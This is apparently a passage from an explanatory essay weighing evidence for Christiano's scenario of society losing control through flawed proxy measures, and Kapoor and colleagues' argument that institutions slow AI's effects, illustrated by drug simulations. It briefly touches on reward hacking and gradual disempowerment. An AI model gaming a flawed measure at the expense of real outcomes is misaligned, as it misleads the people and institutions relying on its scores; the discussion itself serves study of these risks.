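None of the evidence shows a society-wide loss of control in which many institutions cannot abandon flawed measures. Wen and colleagues tested 45 people, and Gao and colleagues tested none. OpenAI depended on a misleading measure but abandoned it without great difficulty. Better evidence for Christiano's scenario would be an institution whose scores improved for years while its results on independent checks got worse, and which kept relying on those scores even after people pointed this out. Gradual disempowerment could happen without flawed measures, so it would need different evidence.

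Kapoor and colleagues argued that society will change more slowly than AI does, because people and organizations, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace. They also saw existing institutions as a source of stability. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. That gives people time to find out whether a drug that scored well in the laboratory works in patients.

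They don't want to keep every such delay, and they asked whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulations. A simulation is a proxy for what happens in patients, and a drug company using AI could search a vast number of molecules for ones that do well in the simulation. Whether this saves lives or mostly finds flaws in the simulation would depend on how often someone still checks the results in people.
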